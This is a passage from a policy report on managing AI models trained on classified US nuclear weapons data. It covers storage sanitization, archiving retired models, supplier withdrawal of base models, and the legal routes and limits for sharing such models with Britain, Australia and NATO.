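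Overwriting a file often counts only as clearing. NIST gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage where the user can reach only 900 GB. Data may remain in the other 124 GB, which could hold nearly 1,500 copies of the 84 MB adapter from the earlier example. NIST also advises against the old practice of overwriting a drive repeatedly, sometimes as many as 39 times.

In cryptographic erase, staff destroy the key needed to read encrypted storage and leave the encrypted data in place. This typically takes a fraction of a second. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. But the encryption must have been on before any sensitive data reached the device, and staff must destroy every copy of the key, including any in a backup or with a third party. In the draft, NIST notes that this may be the only workable option for cloud storage, where the customer cannot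 reach the physical drives. The NNSA could face that situation with its Amazon cloud.

In the final edition, NIST (2025) kept guidance on cryptographic erase but replaced its other technical instructions with a recommendation to follow an industry standard, National Security Agency (NSA) specifications, or another standard the organization has approved.

The NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) is stricter. It applies to the NSA and its contractors rather than to the weapons laboratories, but it covers devices with information up to Top Secret. For solid-state drives, it lists disintegration and burning above 500°C. Staff can demagnetize an ordinary hard disk and then bend its platters, but should burn newer disks that use heat to record data. The manual lists neither overwriting nor cryptographic erase, though it refers readers to separate equipment lists for additional methods.

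AI processors usually hold a model in memory that loses its contents without power. For the common types of this memory, the NSA accepts that an hour with no power, not even from backup batteries, is enough to erase it. A laboratory could therefore keep its expensive processors, provided it also dealt with any permanent memory on the same boards.

After destroying a drive, the NSA makes an "administrative declassification" of the remains, which does not declassify the information the drive held. For example, the ash of a drive that held a warhead design can be recycled while the design stays secret.

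| Method | What remains | Evidence | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | A usable drive | The tool's completion report | Whether it reached every storage area |
| Cryptographic erase | Encrypted data | A record that staff destroyed the key | Other copies of the key, or a future way to break the encryption |
| Removing power | A usable processor | A record of the time without power | Permanent memory on the same board |
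| Physical destruction | Particles or ash | A serial number, witnesses and the remains | Copies on other devices |

NIST recommends a certificate for each sanitized device, recording the device's serial number, the method and tool used, and the people who checked the result. NIST warns that if an organization has lost track of some devices, the certificates cannot show that it sanitized all of them. A laboratory would need to combine the certificates with its inventory of model files, and even then it could not rule out an unrecorded copy like those on Wen Ho Lee's tapes.

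The methods work best together for a model trained on RD. The laboratory could encrypt each model with its own key from the start, destroy the key when it retired the model, and burn the drives when they left service. If the model's backup copies used the same key, destroying it would make them unreadable too and leave unrelated records on the same tapes intact. Models trained on Sigma 14 or 15 data would need extra care because the Department of Energy sets separate destruction controls for those compartments.

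### Reasons to keep one copy

Engineers may need to know years later how they reached a decision, and saving their conversations with the model is often enough. A prompt with its retrieved passages and answer might take up 40 KB, so 3.5 million of these records would fit in the space of one 140 GB model. They show what the engineers read, which matters more for explaining a decision than whether the model would give the same answer again.

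Reproducing the answer is harder than keeping the weights. The laboratory would also need the same software, settings, documents and random choices. Different hardware can change the result because computers round numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. If a machine keeps only three significant figures:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,010

Real processors keep more digits, but a tiny difference can still decide which of two nearly equal tokens the model picks, and each later token depends on that choice. An archived model might therefore give a different answer from the one in the file even if nobody has altered the model.

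Investigating an error is a stronger reason to keep the weights. Suppose engineers discover in 2035 that a model sometimes confused two units of measurement. They can search saved answers for that mistake, but with the weights they can also test which wording triggers it and predict which other analyses it affected. The weights would also help investigators trace a leak by letting them compare the retired model's answers and weights with those of a suspected derivative.

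A laboratory could instead keep the base weights, the training program, its settings and a list of the training documents, and rebuild the model if needed. This is attractive because the classified documents are already in the archive and further training is comparatively quick. The rebuilt model would behave similarly but probably not be identical, so it would be less useful for investigating a rare error or a leak.

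### The cost of guarding it

Storing 140 GB is cheap, but protecting it for decades is not. The laboratory must maintain guards, cleared staff, access records and a list of people who still need to know the contents. If the chance of theft or loss were 0.1 percent a year (an invented figure), the chance over 50 years would be:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The laboratory can reduce the risk by keeping the archived model encrypted, offline and away from the systems that run current models. It can also split the decryption key so that nobody can open the file alone. For example, if a digit of the key is 7, one official could hold a randomly chosen 4 and another could hold 3, which add up to 7. As long as only the last digit of the sum is used, neither official can work out the key's digit from their own number.

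Someone must also be able to run the model. This may not be hard for an open-weight model, because its structure is public and the calculations are mostly multiplication and addition. Engineers could rewrite the program for a future computer and accept small differences in the answers. A closed model may depend on the supplier's own software, and the weights are of little use to someone who doesn't know how to arrange the calculations. The laboratory would want the program and its documentation before archiving a closed model, and would then have to run the archived copy occasionally to check that it still worked.

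On balance, a laboratory has good reason to archive one copy of a model that influenced an important weapons decision, and to set a fixed date for reconsidering that choice. It has little reason to keep an experimental model that nobody relied on, since archiving it would mainly give thieves another target. This distinction could be written into the records schedule before either model exists.

### When a supplier or the government withdraws the base model

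President Trump's February 2026 order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology showed how quickly politics can end the use of a model. According to Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026), the Defense Department widely used Claude on classified and unclassified networks. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that some of the company's technology was already embedded in military platforms. FedScoop reported that the order also applied to the Energy Department, where Idaho National Laboratory was testing Claude for coding.

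Removing Claude took longer than banning it. The military reportedly used it in its attack on Iran even after the ban, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. People with the most customized workflows stood to lose the most from the removal. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, one interviewee worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

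In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that a federal judge, Rita Lin, had found that the Pentagon broke the law when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But a separate case was still pending in Washington, where an appeals court had declined to suspend the restrictions in the meantime, and the Defense Department kept moving away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

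No public evidence shows that any agency had fine-tuned Claude on classified data. If a laboratory had done so and destroyed the model in March, the August ruling would have come too late to save it. An order to stop using a model does not necessarily require destroying it, and records law might forbid doing so. If the licence allowed the laboratory to keep the model, the prudent response would be to stop running it, encrypt it and wait for the courts.

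Companies retire models more often for ordinary commercial reasons. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retired that model on 5 January 2026, about 22 months after releasing it, because of the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. At that pace, a ten-year weapons program would have its base model retired five times.

A model copy on an isolated classified machine keeps working after the supplier shuts down the public version. But it gradually loses support as the supplier's engineers move to newer models and researchers stop looking for the old one's weaknesses. The laboratory would need to test its copy itself against attacks discovered later on similar models.

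### Who fixes the faults

A fault in the software that runs a model is the easiest to fix, because laboratory staff can repair or replace the program without changing the weights. If the fault is in the base weights, the supplier might correct it in a new version but not in the laboratory's derivative. The laboratory could try to transfer the correction by subtracting the old base from the new one and adding the difference. If a weight was 0.50 in the old base, 0.51 in the new one and 0.53 in the derivative, the result is:

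0.53 + (0.51 − 0.50) = 0.54

This requires both bases to have the same structure and works best when the changes are small. It could also disturb what the derivative learned in classified training, so the laboratory would have to retest the whole model.

The supplier may be unable to help with faults that come from the classified training itself. Its engineers might need clearances just to see the question that produced the wrong answer, and those who built the base model may have left the company. The laboratory would therefore have to maintain the model, as it maintains its own design codes. It could pay the supplier for several years of support from cleared staff, but would be unwise to rely on a derivative that its own employees could not retrain or replace.

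### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

As of January 2026, Anthropic had committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models deployed for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to make past models available again. Its stated concerns about retiring models include the loss to users and researchers, and risks to AI safety and possibly to the models' own welfare.

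Anthropic has promised to store the weights of retired models, but not to keep the models available. It made an exception for Opus 3, which it kept available after retirement, but has made no similar commitment for future models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi also worries that the promise lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests that Anthropic arrange for others to take over the weights if it closes.

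Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would not cover a government derivative trained on RD, since the company would not have released it or used it internally. The promise would probably cover the public base model, but a laboratory could not count on getting that model back, because preserving the weights does not oblige the company to supply them. A laboratory that archived a classified adapter would therefore need to keep its own copy of the exact base model, with permission to use it.

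## Sharing a nuclear-trained model with Britain and other allies

A laboratory can destroy its own copies of a model trained on classified nuclear weapons data, but it has to trust another country to guard and eventually destroy any copy it shares. The most likely recipient is Britain, which signed the Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States on 3 July 1958. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's fact sheet *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), no other country has such a comprehensive nuclear agreement with the United States. Cooperation under the agreement is routine. Salisbury CND, an anti-nuclear group, reports in *Nuclear Information Service* (2024), a notice about a longer briefing, that the United States sent Britain 955 non-nuclear weapon parts from 2020 to 2023.

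The fact sheet's priorities for joint weapons work include modelling, design and information technology. Neither the fact sheet nor the agreement's 2024 amendment mentions language models, so they do not show whether the two governments have shared a nuclear-trained model or plan to. Sharing one would have to follow rules that Congress wrote long before such models existed.

### Who may receive Restricted Data

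Section 141 of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, forbids any exchange of Restricted Data (RD) with other countries except as section 144 allows. The U.S. Code sets out these routes in section 144:

| Subsection | Possible recipient | Information | Condition on the recipient or the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | A nation | Civilian reactors, production of special nuclear material, other peaceful uses | No data on designing or making weapons |
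| (b) | A nation or regional defense organization | Data needed for defense plans, training, assessing enemies and compatible delivery systems | Recipient contributes substantially to mutual defense |
| (c)(1) | A nation | Data on atomic weapons | As for (b), and the nation has made "substantial progress" in developing such weapons and needs the data to improve its own |
| (c)(2) | A nation | Military reactors | As for (b) |
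| (d) | A nation | Data needed to account for weapons and their materials, verify a treaty or set classification standards | Cooperation promotes both countries' security |

Under (b) and (c), the President must also determine that sharing the data will promote the common defense and security and will not put them at unreasonable risk. Congress added subsection (c) on 2 July 1958, the day before the agreement with Britain. Until then, the Act had barred the United States from giving even military partners important details of how to design a weapon's nuclear components. Britain met the "substantial progress" test because it had tested a fission bomb in 1952 and a thermonuclear one in 1957.

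A separate rule allows Formerly Restricted Data to go abroad only under an agreement that meets (b) or (d). If a laboratory trained a model on both stockpile numbers and warhead designs, officials would have to satisfy (b) for the numbers and (c)(1) for the designs before sending the weights. The agreement with Britain has clauses that match both.

Section 123 governs the agreements. The recipient must guarantee that it will not pass RD to unauthorized people or beyond its jurisdiction without American consent. The President must approve the agreement in writing and send it to Congress, where it goes to the foreign affairs and armed services committees of both chambers, for 60 days of continuous session. Congress can stop it only by enacting a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

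### From the President's approval to a single exchange

The 2024 amendment went through this process. In *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Amendment to the 1958 Agreement*, Biden (2024) agreed on 16 July with a joint memorandum that the defense and energy secretaries had written in April. The two governments signed the amendment on 25 July, and Biden sent it to Congress four days later. In his letter, reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Agreement between the United States of America* (2024), he made the required finding on risk and attached a classified addendum. The amendment took effect on 14 November, according to a library's catalogue entry for *Agreement between the United States of America and the United Kingdom*.

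*The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), from IPFM, a group of independent experts on fissile materials, identifies the main change as the removal of an end date for transfers of material and equipment. Earlier versions needed regular extensions. Congress therefore no longer has a periodic renewal at which to ask about new kinds of cooperation, such as sharing models.

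Congress does not review each exchange of information. Presidents have delegated their authority under (b) and (c) to the defense and energy secretaries, and the Department of Energy makes the head of the NNSA responsible for exchanges of nuclear weapon data. Specialists do much of the detailed work in joint working groups. British ministers have told Parliament that one of these groups covers computing, and that group would be a natural place to discuss a shared model.

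Officials apply different tests to different subjects. Under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024), the two governments jointly decide what they need to exchange for purposes such as defense planning and training. For weapons design, the government providing the information decides, after consulting the other, whether sharing it is "necessary to improve the recipient Party's atomic weapon design, development or fabrication capability". Officials would therefore have to explain how the model's classified knowledge would improve British weapons work, and a general wish to give British engineers the same chatbot as their American colleagues would not be enough.

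### Sending weights and sending answers

The agreement's definition of classified information includes "information, data, materials, services or any other matter". A model's weights are data, and a system that answers questions is a service, so both can fall under the agreement. Sharing the weights would communicate a different amount of information than sharing access to the system.

Sharing a model's weights communicates only the part of the training data that the model retained. Officials have to approve specific information, but nobody can list what the model retained. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 1,000 reports and may share 990 of them with Britain. The laboratory could not show that the weights reveal nothing from the other ten, and British scientists could question the model for years without leaving any record in the United States. The cautious course is to treat sharing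 the weights as sharing all 1,000 reports. This overstates what Britain would learn, but officials have only the list of training documents to work from.

If the model stays in the United States and British users send it questions, Britain receives only the answers. American staff can log them, limit the subjects and shut the service down. Facts that the model never mentions remain in the United States. Over time, however, the answers could add up to a large archive. Suppose 50 British engineers each receive 20 one-page answers a day:

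50 × 20 × 250 working days = 250,000 answers a year

250,000 × 2 KB = 500 MB

That is nearly as much text as the 600 MB Sandia contributed to the Chandler project, although many answers would overlap. Britain could also train its own model on the answers, so the terms of the service would need to cover distillation.

Nobody could review 1,000 answers each working day before releasing them, so officials would have to approve subjects in advance and rely on imperfect filters. The service would be much safer if its model were trained only on documents that Britain was allowed to see.

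Information would also flow from Britain to the United States. A question about a problem with a British warhead could reveal a British secret, which would then be in the American logs. The United States would have to protect those logs under the same agreement, and Britain might reasonably want to keep its most sensitive questions off the system.

### Releasable data, joint training and shared retrieval

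If Britain needs its own copy of the weights, the safest choice is a model trained solely on documents that officials have approved for release to Britain. Officials would exclude material such as Sigma 14 reports on the vulnerabilities of American weapons, because it would be hard to argue that a British weapon designer needs them. The model could still combine approved documents to produce a fact that Britain isn't supposed to have, so reviewers would need to test the model as well as read its training data.

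American laboratories and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment could use federated training to build a joint model without exchanging documents, but each side would receive weights changed by the other's secret data. Each government would therefore have to review its own data before training began.

A joint model would also complicate the agreement's rules on inventions. If a British government scientist makes an invention "employing or derived from" American information, Britain must generally assign to the United States any American rights it owns in the invention. The same rule applies in reverse. When an engineer gets an idea from a joint model, it may be impossible to tell which country's reports it came from.

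Shared retrieval avoids most of these problems because each country keeps its own archive. Its officials can approve documents one at a time, which lets them apply a test based on what information the recipient needs. An answer that combines American and British reports would need protection as both countries' information.

| | What Britain holds | What officials can approve separately | How they correct a mistake |
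|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained on a broad US archive | The whole model | Nothing smaller than the whole training set | Britain deletes every copy |
| Weights trained on releasable documents | The whole model | Each training document | Britain deletes every copy and receives a new model |
| Joint model | A model with both countries' information | Each country's own training documents | Both countries return to earlier weights and retrain |
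| Question service in the United States | Answers | Users and subjects | The operator replaces the model, but Britain has the old answers |
| Shared retrieval | Answers and retrieved passages | Each document and user | The owner withdraws the document, but Britain may have copied passages |

Retrieval is the best starting point for most work, as it is within the American laboratories. The case for sending weights is stronger for tasks that retrieval handles poorly, or when British engineers cannot rely on a connection to an American system.

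### Passing information to a third country

Under the Mutual Defence Agreement, Britain may pass American information to another country only if the United States either confirms that it has met its own legal requirements for sharing the information with that country and authorizes Britain to pass it on, or tells Britain that it has already given that country the information.

Britain would rarely be able to share a model with another ally on the grounds that the United States had already given that ally some of the same information. If the United States had told the ally about the effects of nuclear explosions, Britain might be free to discuss those facts with it, but could not send it a model that had also learned American warhead designs.

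The agreement has a more flexible rule for physical material that has been mixed and can no longer be told apart. Suppose Britain mixes 60 kg of American uranium with 40 kg of its own. It can transfer 40 kg of the mixture to another country if it keeps 60 kg, even though nobody can separate the original atoms. Each weight in a model can similarly combine the effects of American and British data. But Britain couldn't protect the American information by keeping a share of it, because every copy of the weights could reveal the same secrets. The rule applies only to material, and the drafters had good reason not to extend it to information.

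### Australia and naval propulsion

Australia can receive information that many closer partners in weapons planning cannot. Under AUKUS, its security partnership with Britain and the United States, Australia plans to acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement among the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024) lets the three governments exchange information on naval nuclear propulsion, including RD. This exchange fits subsection (c)(2), which covers military reactors and does not require the recipient to have made progress toward nuclear weapons.

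The agreement does not cover weapons design and forbids any use of the shared information for a nuclear explosive. It also excludes important information on enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. If a laboratory trained one model on both naval reactors and warheads, it could not send the weights to Australia, even with a filter, because Australia could run the model without the filter.

The laboratory could instead train the unclassified base model, or an adapter for it, only on propulsion reports that Australia may receive. The AUKUS agreement extends its conditions to anything that "results from or is derived from" the shared information. This wording gives a clearer basis for controlling the model's weights and answers than a list of protected documents would. Access requires a separate approval in addition to a security clearance, and every computer system that handles the classified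 information must meet the requirements of the American naval propulsion program.

The limits would still apply if Britain sent Australia a joint model. The AUKUS agreement treats the country that first supplied information under the Mutual Defence Agreement as its originator, so American propulsion information still counts as American when Britain passes it on. Neither agreement would let Britain add American weapons design information without permission.

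### NATO's narrower list

NATO has had its own agreement on nuclear information since 1964. Sweden joined on 29 October 2024, and its foreign ministry published the text as *Avtal mellan parterna i nordatlantiska fördraget om samarbete avseende nukleär information* (Utrikesdepartementet, 2024). The United States may share information the alliance needs for defense plans, training, assessing enemies and making delivery systems compatible with American weapons. The permitted subjects include the numbers, locations and yields of weapons available to support NATO, their safety features, and the effects of nuclear explosions.

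The list of information that NATO may receive excludes military reactors and naval propulsion, which are the subjects Australia may study. A model trained on everything on the list therefore could not be shared with Australia, and a model trained on propulsion data could not be shared with NATO. A single model for all the allies would have to be limited to what every one of them may receive, so it would contain very little. Britain could receive both kinds of information under the Mutual Defence Agreement.

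NATO's rules on copying would also affect training. Except in an emergency, nobody may reproduce a Secret or Top Secret document containing American nuclear information without prior US approval. Extracts and translations count as reproductions. Copying documents into a training set would therefore need approval, and so would any chatbot answer that quoted them. An extract takes the classification of the most sensitive paragraph it draws on and is marked ATOMAL.

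Within the alliance, NATO may pass the information to a member state for a NATO mission, but only the people concerned with that mission may see it. Retrieval software could enforce this restriction by checking each user's mission, but sending the same weights to all 32 members could not enforce it, even if every training document came from the permitted list.

### The base model's licence and export status

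An agreement between governments does not change a commercial model's licence, so the supplier of a closed base model would have to permit a copy for Britain. Sharing a model based on Llama would require confirming that Meta's exception for national security work covered the British recipient and the nuclear use.

Export rules apply separately from the licence. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for exports of some closed model weights. It covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and exempted models with published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A common estimate for training is six calculations per weight per token, so for a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on 15 trillion tokens:

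6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

That is about a sixteenth of the threshold, and Llama's published weights would have been exempt anyway. Larger closed models could have needed a licence or an exception for allies. Other export controls can still apply, and they can change between the start of a project and delivery.

The Mutual Defence Agreement allows the United States and Britain to exchange related technology that is subject to export controls, but each must still follow its own laws. An adapter would make sharing a model easier, because Britain could get the base model directly from its supplier and the United States could send only the classified adapter under the agreement. The Restricted Data in the adapter would still need approval under the Atomic Energy Act, even though the base model is public.

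### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States and Britain from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. It also bars them from assisting a country without nuclear weapons "in any way" to make or acquire them. Giving a model's weights to Britain would not breach the first ban, because weights are not a weapon. The second ban does not cover assistance to Britain, because the treaty recognizes it as a nuclear-weapon state.

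The second duty seriously limits sharing with Australia and most NATO members. Article I does not define how much knowledge counts as assistance, but sharing a model that could explain tested weapon designs would be hard to defend. It is less clear whether a country would breach the treaty by sending such a model by mistake. The article also uses "encourage" and "induce", which suggest intent, but a person can assist someone without meaning to.

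Critics have questioned the legality of even the exchanges with Britain. *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (Butler, 2004) reported that this controversy was growing as the two governments were extending the agreement. Later that year, the British lawyers Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin argued that renewal might breach the duty to pursue disarmament in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both governments maintain that the agreement is compatible with the treaty. Critics could raise the same objection to a model that helped Britain design a new warhead, even if Article I allowed the United States to share it.

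### Recalling a shared model

The AUKUS agreement gives each country the right to demand the return or destruction of the information it shared if a partner seriously breaches or terminates the agreement. The 2024 amendment to the Mutual Defence Agreement requires Britain and the United States to keep protecting information after termination, but adds no right to demand its return. If the two countries disagree about how to interpret the Mutual Defence Agreement, they can only consult each other.

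A right to demand a model's return would not guarantee that an ally had given it up. The ally could hand over the original drive but overlook a backup or a derivative model. Paper poses similar problems, since people can copy documents and remember what they read, but someone could use a single forgotten copy of a model to get answers about the whole archive.

The United States could reduce the risk by encrypting the weights before sending them and controlling the keys that approved British hardware needs to run them. It could then disable the model without having to find every encrypted copy. But Britain would be reluctant to rely on such a model to maintain its deterrent, because a dispute with Washington could cut off access when its engineers needed it. If Britain insisted on holding the keys, the United States would have to decide before delivery whether it could accept Britain keeping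 the model permanently.
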